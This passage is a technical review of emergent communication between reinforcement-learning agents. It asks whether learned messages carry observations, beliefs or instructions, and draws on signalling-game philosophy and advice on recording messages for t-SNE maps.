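The receiver needs to know $s_1$ to choose correctly. Until it has learned to use the messages, it is right half the time whatever the sender does, so every message has an average reward of zero and the sender has no reason to prefer any of them. As long as the sender's messages are arbitrary, the receiver gains nothing by using them.

Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) avoids this deadlock by passing error back through the channel, as the digit system does. The corrections to a message depend on what the receiver saw and did in each case, so they do not cancel out as the rewards do.

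The difference was large in practice. In one game, two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to guess the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits and performed optimally, while RIAL failed to learn. Both methods succeeded in the prisoners' riddle with three prisoners, but with four, RIAL beat agents without communication only when all its agents shared the same parameters.

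Gradients through the channel make learning easier, and they favour whatever reduces the receiver's error, which need not be the sender's beliefs. In another of the digit games, agents could send a single bit, which they could use for their digit's colour or for whether it was odd or even. The rules made knowing odd or even more valuable than knowing the colour. Training in such a game would not push agents to use the bit for the sender's confidence.

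The channel can also shape the messages. DIAL adds noise to the channel during training to prepare the agents for sending bits. In the riddle, the messages formed two groups with noise and one central group without it. Distinct groups of messages may therefore reflect the channel as much as the sender's beliefs.

Another system from 2016, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus's CommNet, sends real-valued messages and also passes gradients through the channel. As Vanneste, Somers and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication*, each agent turns its observation into an internal vector and sends the vector itself. The receiver averages the vectors from all the other agents and combines the average with its own vector. The agents can repeat this exchange several times before they act.

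Vanneste and colleagues tested whether averaging messages destroys information. They gave each agent a label and asked it how many other agents had the same one. Three agents with 24 possible labels and messages of 16 numbers earned 99% of the maximum reward, compared with 38% without communication. In a smaller version with eight labels, the agents used only two of the four numbers in each message. They placed the labels along a curve, so that nearly every pair of labels had a different average. Training had adapted the code to the way receivers would process it. The messages carried only the sender's observation, because that was what the task required.

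Averaging also works for combining beliefs, at least at first, because a receiver can pool log-beliefs by averaging the messages it gets, much as the digit agents pool their final scores.

This fails when agents exchange beliefs repeatedly, because they count the same evidence more than once. Suppose two agents each have one reading of A, which puts both at 4 to 1. They exchange beliefs, multiply the odds, and correctly arrive at 16 to 1. If they exchange and multiply again, they arrive at 256 to 1, although there are still only two readings. To avoid this, the receiver has to discount what it has already counted, or the sender has to send only evidence that is new since its last message. The sufficient-statistic argument is therefore weaker for messages than for memory, because a belief is enough for the agent that holds it, but a teammate may do better with a different message, such as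 one with only the new evidence.

### Training messages to reconstruct or predict

Other methods give the messages their own training target, the simplest being the sender's observation. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) gave each agent an autoencoder, which compressed features of what the agent currently saw into a discrete message and learned to reconstruct those features from it. No gradients passed between the agents, and only the receiving side learned from reward.

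| Task and measure | No messages | Messages trained by reward | Messages trained by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the category of a partner's photograph (average reward) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Open a red door, then a blue one (average reward) | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| Reach a goal in a grid (steps, fewer is better) | 169 | 185 | 104 |

When the researchers also trained the messages on reward, the agents did worse in the first two tasks and about the same in the third. This suggests that a stable code can be more useful than one that keeps changing as it adapts to the task, even if the stable code is learned without regard to what the receiver needs.

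The sender computes each of these messages from its current view alone, so they cannot contain a belief built up over time. The messages still formed meaningful clusters on a t-SNE map. Lin and colleagues note that the training target leads agents to share what they see indiscriminately, so the method may fail where they need to be selective.

A more recent system, presented in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025), has the agents predict things they cannot see. Each agent's message is its whole memory vector, and the agent decides at each step whether to broadcast it. During training, additional layers try to predict all the agents' movements and future rewards from this vector, and a central program supplies the correct answers. The designers discard these layers after training, but by then the training has changed what the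 memory vector contains.

In a football simulation with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, agents trained with both kinds of prediction scored in 83.64% of episodes. Agents trained without the movement predictions scored in 19.14%, and agents trained with neither kind scored in 8.35%. In a pursuit game with a limit of 40 steps, agents trained with the predictions took 22 steps on average. Agents trained without them took 39, so they seldom finished early. Each agent's memory vector guides its own actions and also serves as its message, so these comparisons do not show how much of the benefit came through communication.

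Huang and colleagues call the memory vector a "belief state", but their training target is narrower than a belief. Training penalizes squared error, so the best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. If a teammate is equally likely to go left or right, the best prediction is that it will stay in the middle. In one of their examples, an agent that had received no news for a while predicted shorter movements for its teammates. They interpret this as growing uncertainty, and averaging over several possible directions would indeed shorten the predicted movement. Someone who saw only the prediction could not tell this uncertainty from a confident expectation that the teammates would slow down.

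*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) connects messages to the world state without using reward. Each agent sends a discrete message based on its current observation and learns to reconstruct that observation from the whole team's messages. Another term in the objective keeps the distribution of messages close to a fixed distribution. The method of Lin and colleagues is a special case without this term, in which each agent reconstructs its observation from only its own message.

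This training works even when the sender gets no reward. In one test, an agent could see where a reward was buried in a four-by-four grid but never received any of it. Its partner could dig but could not see the spot. Agents that learned messages as actions did not solve this problem. With the new method, the partner found the reward faster and the pair earned more. When the researchers replaced the messages with random ones or with zeros, performance dropped sharply.

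The authors interpret the team's messages, taken together, as an estimate of the world state. But their formal model defines the world state as the combination of what all the agents see, so reconstructing every observation is enough to reconstruct it. Each message still encodes one agent's current observation. Their experiments cannot show whether a message carries an observation or a belief, because the informed agent sees the relevant fact directly and has nothing to be uncertain about.

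Training can also favor messages that help predict what agents will observe next. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) introduced MARC, which adds a penalty to the usual training on reward. The penalty on the messages is the squared error of an LSTM that predicts the agents' next observations from their past observations and messages. Of the methods tested in a pursuit game with heavy penalties for trying to catch the prey alone, only MARC and CommNet succeeded. MARC also performed more consistently across other tasks.

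To motivate the penalty, Pina and colleagues prove that knowing past messages never increases uncertainty about the next observation. This is true of any message, including random noise, so the theorem does not show that a message is informative. They also report that the penalty lowered the entropy of the messages in one episode from about 2.07 to 1.28, which they take as a sign of less ambiguity. But the values in the messages had shrunk from about ±10 to about ±4. The entropy of a continuous quantity falls when its scale shrinks, and this change of scale would be enough to explain the whole drop.

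### What favours a belief over an observation or an instruction

One of the two system features that matter most here is whether the message head can draw on memory. If it receives only the current observation, its messages cannot carry beliefs built up over several steps, however well they cluster by world state.

Whether training puts beliefs into messages also depends on what the receiver knows for itself. Suppose a sender thinks the parcel is in room A and the receiver must open a door. If the receiver has no evidence of its own, "the parcel is probably in A" and "open A" lead to the same action and the same reward, so training on reward cannot favour one over the other. If the receiver has a reading that favours B by 9 to 1, it should open B when the sender's odds for A are 4 to 1, but A when they are 16 to 1. An instruction to open A does not distinguish between these cases, so the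 team does best only if the message conveys how strong the sender's evidence is.

| Method | What training adjusts messages to do | Content this favours |
|---|---|---|
| RIAL | Earn a higher reward | Whatever improves the receiver's action, including instructions |
| DIAL and CommNet | Reduce the receiver's error | Whatever the receiver lacks, which depends on the task |
| Autoencoder (Lin and colleagues) | Preserve the sender's current view | Observations |
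| Predicting teammates (Huang and colleagues) | Reveal the team's movements and rewards | Average expectations about teammates, including their next moves |
| State inference (Yoshida and Taniguchi) | Let the team's messages jointly reveal every agent's view | Observations, which together describe the world state |
| MARC (Pina and colleagues) | Earn reward and help predict the next observations | Observations that bear on what comes next |

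Several features of the digit system favour messages that carry beliefs: the message head reads a memory vector, error flows back from the receiver to the sender, and each receiver has its own patches to weigh against the messages it receives. But a sender could also satisfy the training objective by passing on only its newest evidence and leaving its teammates to add it up.

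## Deciding what to look for: an observation, a belief or a planned action

Messages could cluster by digit even if an agent sent only its newest evidence, or instructions that depended on the digit. Broadcasting beliefs is therefore one of several possible explanations for the clusters. The phrase is also ambiguous, since agents can share beliefs in more than one way. Anyone who wants to test the claim should first define it precisely, because a test that rules out one alternative may not rule out another.

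### Four things a message could carry

Suppose a digit agent has uncovered part of an image that might show a 4 or a 9. Its latest patch is blank, it considers a 4 somewhat more likely, and it is about to move up. The digit is a 9. The agent's message might reflect any of these facts.

| Content | In this example | When it differs from the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | A blank patch | Two agents see the same patch after different histories |
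| Belief | 60% for 4, 35% for 9, 5% for the rest | |
| Planned action | Move up | Two agents with the same belief are in different places and need to go different ways |
| World state | 9 | The evidence has misled the agent |

A message can depend on the digit only through what its sender has observed and received. If $S$ is the digit, $\eta$ the sender's history and $M$ its message, then

$$I(S; M) \le I(S; \eta)$$

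where $I$ is mutual information. Observations, beliefs and planned moves all depend on the image, so a message that carries any of them will usually reveal something about the digit. "The messages reveal the digit" is therefore a much weaker claim than "the messages carry beliefs".

Misleading images help separate the two claims. If an agent mistakes a 9 for a 4 and its messages carry its belief, they should resemble the messages it sends about real 4s. If its messages still reveal the 9, the agent's memory must contain evidence that it doesn't use in its prediction.

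The word "belief" is also ambiguous. It could mean the distribution that Bayes' rule would give for the agent's history. Researchers could compute this exactly in the T-Maze, but not in the digit system, because nobody knows the exact probability of each patch of handwriting given each digit. It could also mean the distribution that the network would output if it had to answer now, which in the digit system is the softmax of the agent's ten raw scores. A badly calibrated network may give a digit 99% probability when its evidence supports only 80%, and its messages could then match one distribution but not the other. Mousavi and colleagues presumably use "internal belief" to mean something closer to the network's own distribution.

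An agent may also have beliefs that it leaves out of its messages. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, built agents that cook together in a simulated kitchen. Each agent keeps explicit probabilities for who is doing which task and for what is in the parts of the kitchen it cannot see. When it is unsure enough about who is doing what, it broadcasts a sentence. These sentences are only about who is doing what, as the researchers point out, so the agent's beliefs about the unseen parts of the kitchen never reach its teammates directly.

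### One example, three codes

The parcel example shows how much these contents can differ when the sender and receiver each take two readings instead of one. As before, the odds start even and each sensor is right 80% of the time. Errors in the four readings are independent. The sender sends one message, and the receiver then guesses the room.

The sender might encode its latest reading, its best guess (tossing a coin if its readings conflict), or its full belief. The best guess can also serve as an instruction, since "it is in A" and "open A" would be the same signal.

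| Message | Receiver's accuracy | Bits about the room | Bits about the sender's belief beyond its latest reading | Receiver's remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 0 | 0 | 0.539 |
| Latest reading | 0.896 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.406 |
| Best guess | 0.896 | 0.278 | 0.314 | 0.406 |
| Full belief | 0.896 | 0.461 | 0.904 | 0.309 |

Without a message, both of the receiver's readings are right 64% of the time, and they conflict 32% of the time. The receiver tosses a coin when they conflict, so its accuracy is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If the sender shares its latest reading, the receiver can follow the majority of three readings, which is right with probability $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$. Sharing the sender's best guess instead gives the same accuracy, because that guess is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the receiver's readings.

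The full belief is equivalent to both of the sender's readings, so it gives the receiver four votes. A fourth vote can't reverse a majority of three. At most it creates a tie, which moves the receiver from 4-to-1 odds to even odds. The fourth vote therefore gives the receiver a better sense of how confident to be, but doesn't make it right more often.

The column for the sender's belief comes closest to measuring whether messages carry beliefs. It gives the conditional mutual information $I(M; b \mid o)$, the number of bits that the message $M$ provides about the sender's belief $b$ to someone who already knows the sender's latest observation $o$. If the latest reading was A, the earlier reading agrees with it 68% of the time, which gives the sender odds of 16 to 1 in favor of A, and conflicts with it 32% of the time, which gives even odds. Someone who knows only the latest reading therefore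 has 0.904 bits of uncertainty about the belief. A message containing the full belief removes all of this uncertainty, one containing the sender's best guess removes about a third, and one containing the latest reading removes none.

A message with the latest reading gives someone who already knows the sender's belief another 0.32 bits about that reading, because the belief does not show which reading came last when the readings conflict. The other two codes add no such information. Probes can estimate these differences in real messages, but a message with only a best guess would pass a test for information about the belief beyond the latest observation. To show that messages carry a full belief, one also has to show that confident and unsure senders send different messages when they favour the same answer.

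Whether training would favour the belief code depends on the reward. If the team earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, all three codes earn 0.896 on average, so this reward favours none of them. A reward for calibrated confidence favours the belief code. If the penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the receiver gave to the correct room, the average penalty is the remaining uncertainty in the table, which is lowest for the full belief.

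Mousavi and colleagues suggest the plain distance, which encourages overconfidence and does not favour the belief code in this example. With only two rooms, the best prediction is complete certainty in the likelier one, and all three codes give an average distance of about 0.147. With three or more plausible digits, hedging can sometimes reduce the distance, so the codes may give different results. Still, a reward based on a numerical prediction does not necessarily reward agents for conveying confidence.

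The tie in accuracy depends on how much evidence each agent has. If the sender takes four readings and the receiver still takes two, the receiver's accuracy is 0.896 with the latest reading, 0.927 with the best guess and 0.942 with the full belief. A guess based on four readings is right 89.6% of the time, which gives odds of 8.6 to 1. If the receiver's own two readings agree, their odds are 16 to 1, so the guess can't outweigh them. But if all four of the sender's readings agree, its full belief gives odds of 256 to 1 and should outweigh the receiver's readings. As in the earlier case of a receiver with strong evidence of its own, even a reward for correct guesses favours the belief code.

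### What "shared" can mean

Agents share a code if a message has the same content whichever agent sends it. They can share beliefs by agreeing, which means their probability distributions match, or by pooling, which means each agent's distribution takes account of the evidence all of them have gathered. Any of these three can occur without the others.

Two agents that each read A once both hold odds of 4 to 1, so they agree without having communicated. Pooling their evidence would put them at 16 to 1. If one reads A and the other reads B, they may report their readings in a common code while disagreeing completely. After several steps, two agents identifying a clearly written 7 would agree that it was a 7 if both had seen enough of it, even with the channel switched off, so agreement alone is poor evidence of communication.

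The digit agents run the same network, so equal memory vectors always produce equal messages. But agents with equal beliefs can have different memory vectors, for example because they are in different places, so their messages may differ. Their shared parameters therefore make a common code for beliefs plausible but don't guarantee it.

Pooling doesn't require a common code. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) describes two observers who each have partial information about which of four states holds. One signals red or green to distinguish states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4. The other signals blue or yellow to distinguish odd-numbered states from even-numbered ones. A receiver that gets both signals can identify the state exactly. The receiver has pooled the senders' evidence, but the group has no common belief, because each sender still knows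 only half of what the receiver knows.

Pooling can also reduce error. In another of Skyrms's models, three senders each observe which of two states holds, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The receiver cannot tell the senders apart and can only count their signals. If it follows the majority, its error rate falls to 2.8%. In simulations, the senders' code and the receiver's majority rule almost always evolved together. The digit agents are similarly unable to tell senders apart, because each agent averages its neighbours' decoded messages.

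"Broadcast" is also ambiguous. It could mean that agents send their beliefs or that they end up with a pooled belief. The first claim concerns only the messages, but the second also depends on the receivers, who can ignore a neighbour's belief even if it is in every message. Testing the second claim therefore requires intervening on what agents receive.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agents that exchange beliefs repeatedly can come to agree by counting the same evidence more than once. The two agents that should have stopped at 16 to 1 reached a false 256 to 1 when they exchanged beliefs a second time, and another round would take them to 65,536 to 1. They share a code and hold identical beliefs, but the repeated exchanges give them no new evidence.

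Odds of 256 to 1 would be correct if four independent readings all favoured A, so the number alone is not evidence of a mistake. The mistake makes the agents overconfident, because they are 99.6% sure when two agreeing readings are right about 94.1% of the time. This raises the average logarithmic penalty from 0.323 to 0.476 bits, even though the agents still choose the same room.

Double counting can change the choice as well. Suppose a receiver has read B twice, which puts the odds at 16 to 1 for B. A sender has read A once, so its belief is 4 to 1 for A, and it sends that belief three times. If the receiver treats each message as new evidence, it multiplies the odds for A by four each time and ends at 4 to 1 for A, when the correct odds are 4 to 1 for B.

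To pool correctly, the agents have to remove whatever evidence they already have in common. If the odds start even and the agents' separate pieces of evidence err independently, this is a subtraction in terms of log-odds $\lambda$:

$$\lambda_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 - \lambda_{\text{common}}$$

In the example with two agents, $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_{\text{common}}$ all equal $\log 16$ after the first exchange. A second exchange correctly leaves them at $\log 16$. With more agents, the common part is harder to work out, because the same reading may reach a receiver through several neighbours.

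Agents can avoid this runaway confidence by sending only new evidence. They can also avoid it if each receiver keeps only the latest message from each sender and senders leave out what they have heard from others. Averaging log-odds prevents it too, since the average of two beliefs at 16 to 1 is still 16 to 1. But the average of two independent beliefs at 4 to 1 is only 4 to 1, so averaging undercounts new evidence. The digit agents average messages after a learned layer decodes them, then pass the result through a recurrent network, so their architecture does not determine whether they count evidence correctly.

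Explicit probabilities do not remove the risk either. In the kitchen system, an agent updates its belief about the division of tasks by multiplying together the likelihoods of all the utterances so far:

$$P(d \mid H) \propto P(d) \prod_t P(u_t \mid d)\, P(a_t \mid s_t, d)$$

Here $d$ is a possible division of tasks, $H$ is the history, and $u_t$, $a_t$ and $s_t$ are the utterances, actions and state at step $t$. The product counts every utterance as new evidence about the division of tasks. If an agent's later utterance is partly based on what a teammate told it earlier, the same evidence is counted twice. Groholski and colleagues measured how quickly their agents finished tasks, which does not show whether the agents' confidence was justified. With part of the kitchen out of sight, communication saved 18 time steps on average.

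### Meaning as belief and meaning as behaviour

One can also define a message's meaning by its effect on a listener, instead of by the sender's internal state. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) set out to translate the vectors that trained agents exchange into English phrases. They had no existing translations to learn from, so they had to define when a vector and a phrase mean the same thing.

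They considered two definitions of when messages mean the same thing. Under the semantic definition, the messages lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. Under the pragmatic definition, they lead the listener to the same behaviour.

An example from Andreas and colleagues shows how the semantic and pragmatic translations can differ. One language has a separate word for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. A speaker sees a large hexagon, and a listener has to pull a lever according to whether the shape is large or small. The semantic translation of "hexagon" is "many", because this brings the listener's belief closest to the truth. The pragmatic translation is "few", because only that word guarantees that the listener pulls the lever for large shapes, even though it gives the listener a false belief about the shape.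 Andreas and colleagues chose the semantic definition because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

To apply it, they treat the listener as a Bayesian reasoner. Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes and $x_b$ what the listener observes. After a message $m$, the listener should believe

$$\beta(m, x_b) = P(x_a \mid m, x_b) = \frac{P(m \mid x_a)\, P(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x_a'} P(m \mid x_a')\, P(x_a', x_b)}$$

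The quality of a translation from $m$ to $m'$ is then the average difference between the beliefs that they warrant:

$$q(m, m') = \mathbb{E}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( \beta(m, x_b) \,\|\, \beta(m', x_b) \big) \big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The average weights each situation by how likely speakers are to use both messages in it. The best translation has the lowest $q$. Because the sums are too large to compute, the program estimates them from sampled situations.

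This criterion does not depend on what the listener does, but Andreas and colleagues proved that it limits how much a translation can harm performance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the listener takes the best action given its belief, and $q(m, m') \le D$, then using the translation lowers expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. Pinsker's inequality implies that the total variation distance between the two beliefs, which measures how much their probabilities differ, is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$ on average. The listener may therefore overrate the action it takes and underrate the action it should have taken, each by up to that much. Together these errors lower expected reward by at most $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$.

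The bound is loose. Suppose a message warrants 80% confidence in room A and its translation warrants 94%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.115, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.48, but a listener with no evidence of its own opens room A either way and loses nothing. Once $D$ reaches 0.5, the bound is uninformative because it allows a loss of 1, the whole range of rewards.

More importantly, although similar beliefs are guaranteed to lead to similar rewards, similar rewards do not imply similar beliefs. The driving game in the same paper illustrates this. Two cars that cannot see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. The paper uses nearly 400 recorded games between pairs of people, with more than 2,000 messages, to translate between the people's phrases and the agents' vectors. It compares belief matching with random translation and with a "direct"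 method that picks the message most probable in the situations where the original occurs.

| Translation | Agent identifies a human speaker's situation | Simulated human identifies an agent's situation | Reward when an agent drives with a recorded human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| Direct | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.49 |
| Belief matching | 0.61 | 0.57 | 1.54 |

In the identification tests, the listener chose between two possible situations, so chance is 0.50. Belief matching was the best translation method on every measure, but it fell well short of agents that shared a language, which identified each other's situations 85% of the time and earned a reward of 1.93. Direct translation did worse than chance at conveying the speaker's situation, yet earned almost as much reward as belief matching. Judging the translations by reward alone would therefore have missed most of the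 difference in what they conveyed.

The simulated human agreed with real people's judgements 77% of the time in this game. The reward test replayed a person's recorded moves and messages, so the human driver could not respond to the agent. The rewards therefore measure only whether the agent could use translated human messages.

In this work, "belief" refers to what a listener should conclude about the speaker's observation, described by the distribution $\beta$, and not to what the speaker itself believes. The trained agents have memory vectors, so their messages may also depend on earlier events, but Andreas and colleagues found it simpler to estimate $P(m \mid x_a)$ with a separate model that takes only the current observation as input. This model would not distinguish two messages that reflect different histories but occur with the same observations. The method is well suited to finding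 out what a speaker sees, but finding out what the speaker has come to believe would require a richer description of its situation.

### Signals that get their meaning from use

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem since 1969, when David Lewis introduced signalling games to explain how words could acquire meaning by convention. A sender observes a state and sends a signal, and a receiver that sees only the signal chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players receive 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. The signals mean nothing at first. Lewis calls the players' strategies a signalling system if together they always produce the correct act. As with the prisoners' light bulb, swapping the signals would work equally well, so their meaning is conventional.

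Skyrms replaced Lewis's rational players with evolving populations, and pointed out that the same equations describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning. Evolution nearly always leads to a signalling system when there are two equally likely states, but it can get stuck when the probabilities are unequal or there are three states. In a pooling equilibrium (an unrelated use of the word), the sender ignores the state, the receiver ignores the signal, and neither gains by changing alone. In a partial pooling equilibrium, the sender uses one signal for two states. Agents may therefore learn to send the same message for two digits because training stopped improving, even though separate messages would earn more reward.

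*The flow of information in signaling games* (Skyrms) defines a signal's content by how the signal changes the probabilities of the states. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) uses a simpler version, in which a signal's informational content is the list of probabilities of the states given that signal. This list has the same form as a belief, but the sender may never hold that belief. In the two-agent example, the best guess "A" has the informational content (0.8, 0.2), but the sender's own belief is always either about 94% for one room or 50% for each. The 80% is an average over confident and undecided senders.

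Shea and colleagues argue that informational content is not enough, because signals would have it even if the receiver always responded in the worst possible way. They add functional content, which depends on the states that help keep a signal in use. To find it, they work out the payoff the players could get without signals. They then identify the states in which the receiver's response to the signal earns both players more than this, and weight these states by how likely they are and how much the players gain.

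One of their examples has three equally likely states but only two signals. The sender uses the same signal for states 1 and 2, so that signal's informational content is half state 1 and half state 2. The receiver responds to it with an act that earns 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Without signals, the best single act would earn an average of 4, so the players gain nothing from the signal in state 2, and its functional content is state 1 alone.

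Functional content can be false. A vervet monkey's snake call means "snake" even if most calls are false alarms, because responding to it has been useful when there were snakes. Similarly, a message that helps the digit agents when the image is a 4 could mean "4", and would be false when an agent sends it about a misread 9. Informational content can't be false in this way, because it includes the chance that the image is a 9. But functional content depends on what receivers do with a message and what they gain by it, so recorded messages alone are not enough to identify it.

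### Reports and instructions

In a signalling system, the signal for state 1 always leads to act 1, so it could mean "the state is 1" or "do act 1". *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke, 2012) describes such meanings as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives. Lewis had noticed this earlier and suggested that a signal is a report (an indicative) if the receiver has to deliberate about what to do, an instruction (an imperative) if the sender has to deliberate, and neutral if either description fits.

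Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, applies this distinction to animals. When vervets hear the snake call, they stand up and look around before deciding what to do, so the call resembles a report. When they hear the leopard call, they run up a tree at once, as if it were an instruction. California ground squirrels seem to have separate calls for birds of prey and ground predators, but they sometimes use the "bird" call for a nearby ground predator and the "ground" call for a distant bird. The calls may signal how urgently to respond. If so, someone who labelled each call only by type of predator would find a strong association but misunderstand what the call means.

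Huttegger argues that the simplest signalling games have too little structure to separate reports from instructions, and proposes a game in which the players must also coordinate on who deliberates. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reviews this proposal and the objections to it. One objection is that linguists do not classify sentences by who deliberated. Another is that every signal in Huttegger's game still carries perfect information about both the state and the act.

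Chen also describes a game by Kevin Zollman that avoids the second problem. One sender has to get two receivers to perform different acts, and the state determines who should do what. The sender can give both receivers the same signal, which identifies the state, and leave each to work out its own act. Or it can send each receiver a different signal, which identifies the act for that receiver but not the state. Zollman counts a signal as a report if it carries perfect information about the state but not the act, and as an instruction if it carries perfect information about the act but not the state.

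This suggests comparing how much a learned message reveals about the world state with how much it reveals about what its receivers do next. It also gives a modest reason to expect agents that broadcast to send reports rather than instructions, because they cannot send each neighbour a different message. But a sender could put several instructions into one message, and a team of two has only one receiver. In the digit system, the training schedule is stronger evidence against instructions about movement, because the messages developed while every agent moved at random.

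In Chen's own game, each message has two parts. The sender sees two features of the state, and the receiver sees a third. One of the sender's features determines whether the receiver needs to consult its own feature to find the right act. In some equilibria, each part of the message tracks one of the sender's features, so an analyst could read the parts separately. Chen interprets one part as a marker that distinguishes instructions from reports, but acknowledges that it could equally be a plain report of one feature. In other equilibria, the players do just as well, but one part of the message has no constant meaning and can be understood only together with the other. There are 8 equilibria of the first kind and 16 of the second, and about a third of the simulated players that reached either kind ended up with a readable code. An analyst who examines the twelve numbers in a digit agent's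 message one at a time could therefore miss content that depends on their combination.

### Whether simple signals have a definite content

A sceptic may object that there is no fact about what such signals mean. In *Models, Information and Meaning*, Artiga gives reasons to doubt that meaning is simply some kind of information. Any signal carries information about countless things. Researchers have defined informational content in several incompatible ways, each useful for some purpose. Most of these definitions have trouble explaining how a signal could be false.

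Artiga's main argument concerns what Jonathan Birch has called the partition problem. To compute a signal's content, a modeller first has to divide the world into states. A model of vervet calls might include eagles, leopards and snakes, or feathers, spotted fur and scales. If the modeller is free to choose, the content depends on the modeller's interests. If there is a principled way to choose, such as picking the things that affect the monkeys' survival, then that principle, rather than the measure of information, probably explains what the signal means.

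The same problem arises with learned messages. Labelling them by digit divides the world into ten states, but the messages may depend more directly on loops, slant or the amount of ink, all of which vary with the digit. Trained agents are arguably easier to interpret than monkeys, because their designer defined the reward in terms of digits, not loops. In the terms of Shea and colleagues, digits are the states whose differences affect the payoff, so they are a principled choice for functional content. This argument is weaker for single messages in the middle of an episode, when a teammate may gain more from information about a loop than from an early guess at the digit.

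In *Propositional Content in Signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2018) reply instead that definite content "crystallizes out" as signalling settles into a pattern. If so, asking what a code means makes little sense while training is still changing it, and researchers should freeze the network before they inspect its messages.

*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) would not count even a frozen and perfectly accurate code as meaningful language. It argues that language users do more than conform to norms about when to say what. They can also appeal to those norms when challenged, dispute them, and repair misunderstandings. The digit agents can do none of this. But the claim that they broadcast beliefs requires only that their messages depend on their beliefs in a way that a receiver could use, not that they assert anything in this demanding sense.

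Artiga also proposes using these measures more modestly, to learn about signals without defining their meaning. Cartographers similarly use many projections of the Earth, each accurate in some respects and distorted in others, without having to choose one as the true picture. Instead of asking what a learned message really means, researchers can ask questions with numerical answers, such as how much information it carries about the digit, the latest patch, the sender's confidence or the next move. This requires recording all of these quantities alongside each message.

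## Recording messages and making the t-SNE map

A map of messages starts from a table with one row for each message. To fill the table, a researcher freezes the trained network so that every message uses the same code, runs the agents on images they did not train on, and records each agent's observation, message and action at every step. Held-out images matter because a network is often more confident on images it was trained on. The MNIST test set has more than enough held-out images.

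### What to record

Each row of the table needs the message, its source image and episode, the time step, the true digit, the sender, and the sender's position, patch, current prediction and next move. The researcher can later colour the map only by variables recorded in the table.

At step $t$, a digit agent looks at patch $o_i(t)$, composes message $m_i(t+1)$ and then moves, so the patch, message and move belong in the same row. Matching $m_i(t)$ with $o_i(t)$ would pair each message with a patch its sender had not yet seen when composing it. Labeling each message by the number of patches its sender had seen by then is safer.

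The digit agents predict only at the end of an episode, but the researcher can apply their prediction layers to the store $c$ after any step. Softmax then gives ten probabilities, and the researcher should record all ten in the table because they show how confident the agent is. These layers were trained only on the final memory vector, so their output after two or three patches may be a poor guide to what the network has inferred.

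It also helps to record messages under both learned and random movement. Agents that have learned where to look move according to what they have seen, so their positions depend on the digit, and messages containing only the sender's coordinates could partly cluster by digit. In a random walk, position is independent of the digit. The agents learned their code while moving at random, so random movement is familiar to them.

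### Which messages to include

If Mousavi and colleagues used two agents, their 500 trajectories produced 1,000 messages at each step and 9,000 in all. Far fewer of these were independent, because two agents on the same image see the same handwriting and exchange messages, and each agent's memory vector is an update of the one from the previous step. Messages from one episode may therefore form their own small cluster.

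Maps of other data show this effect. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, mapped 3,450 human genotypes from 26 populations. Some of the small clusters in their t-SNE map were single families.

If a researcher puts all 9,000 digit messages in one map, each message has 17 others from the same image. If t-SNE gives each message about 30 effective neighbours, more than half of them could come from its own episode. To check for this, the researcher can find each message's ten nearest neighbours in the original twelve dimensions and count how many share its image. There are 900 messages per digit, so only about 2% of the other messages for the same digit come from the same image. A much higher share among the nearest neighbours means that the map mostly shows episodes.

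Using one time step per map and a different image for every trajectory largely avoids the problem, because each message is then related to only one other, its partner's. Keeping one randomly chosen sender per image removes that link too. Adding images is a better way to get more points than adding time steps, because a map can have many points and still reflect the peculiarities of a few episodes. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ran this risk by comparing two methods on a map made from only the last three episodes of each.

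### How t-SNE places the points

t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), turns the distances between messages into affinities, which are high for near neighbours and close to zero for distant pairs. It then searches for an arrangement of points in the plane with similar affinities. It doesn't use the digit labels, which only determine the colours of the points.

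Let $x_i$ be the message in row $i$, a list of twelve numbers, and let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$. The affinity of message $j$ to message $i$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k \ne i} g_{ik}}, \qquad g_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

For each $i$, these affinities sum to one. The width $\sigma_i$ determines how quickly they fall with distance. The user does not choose the widths directly but sets a perplexity, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that satisfies

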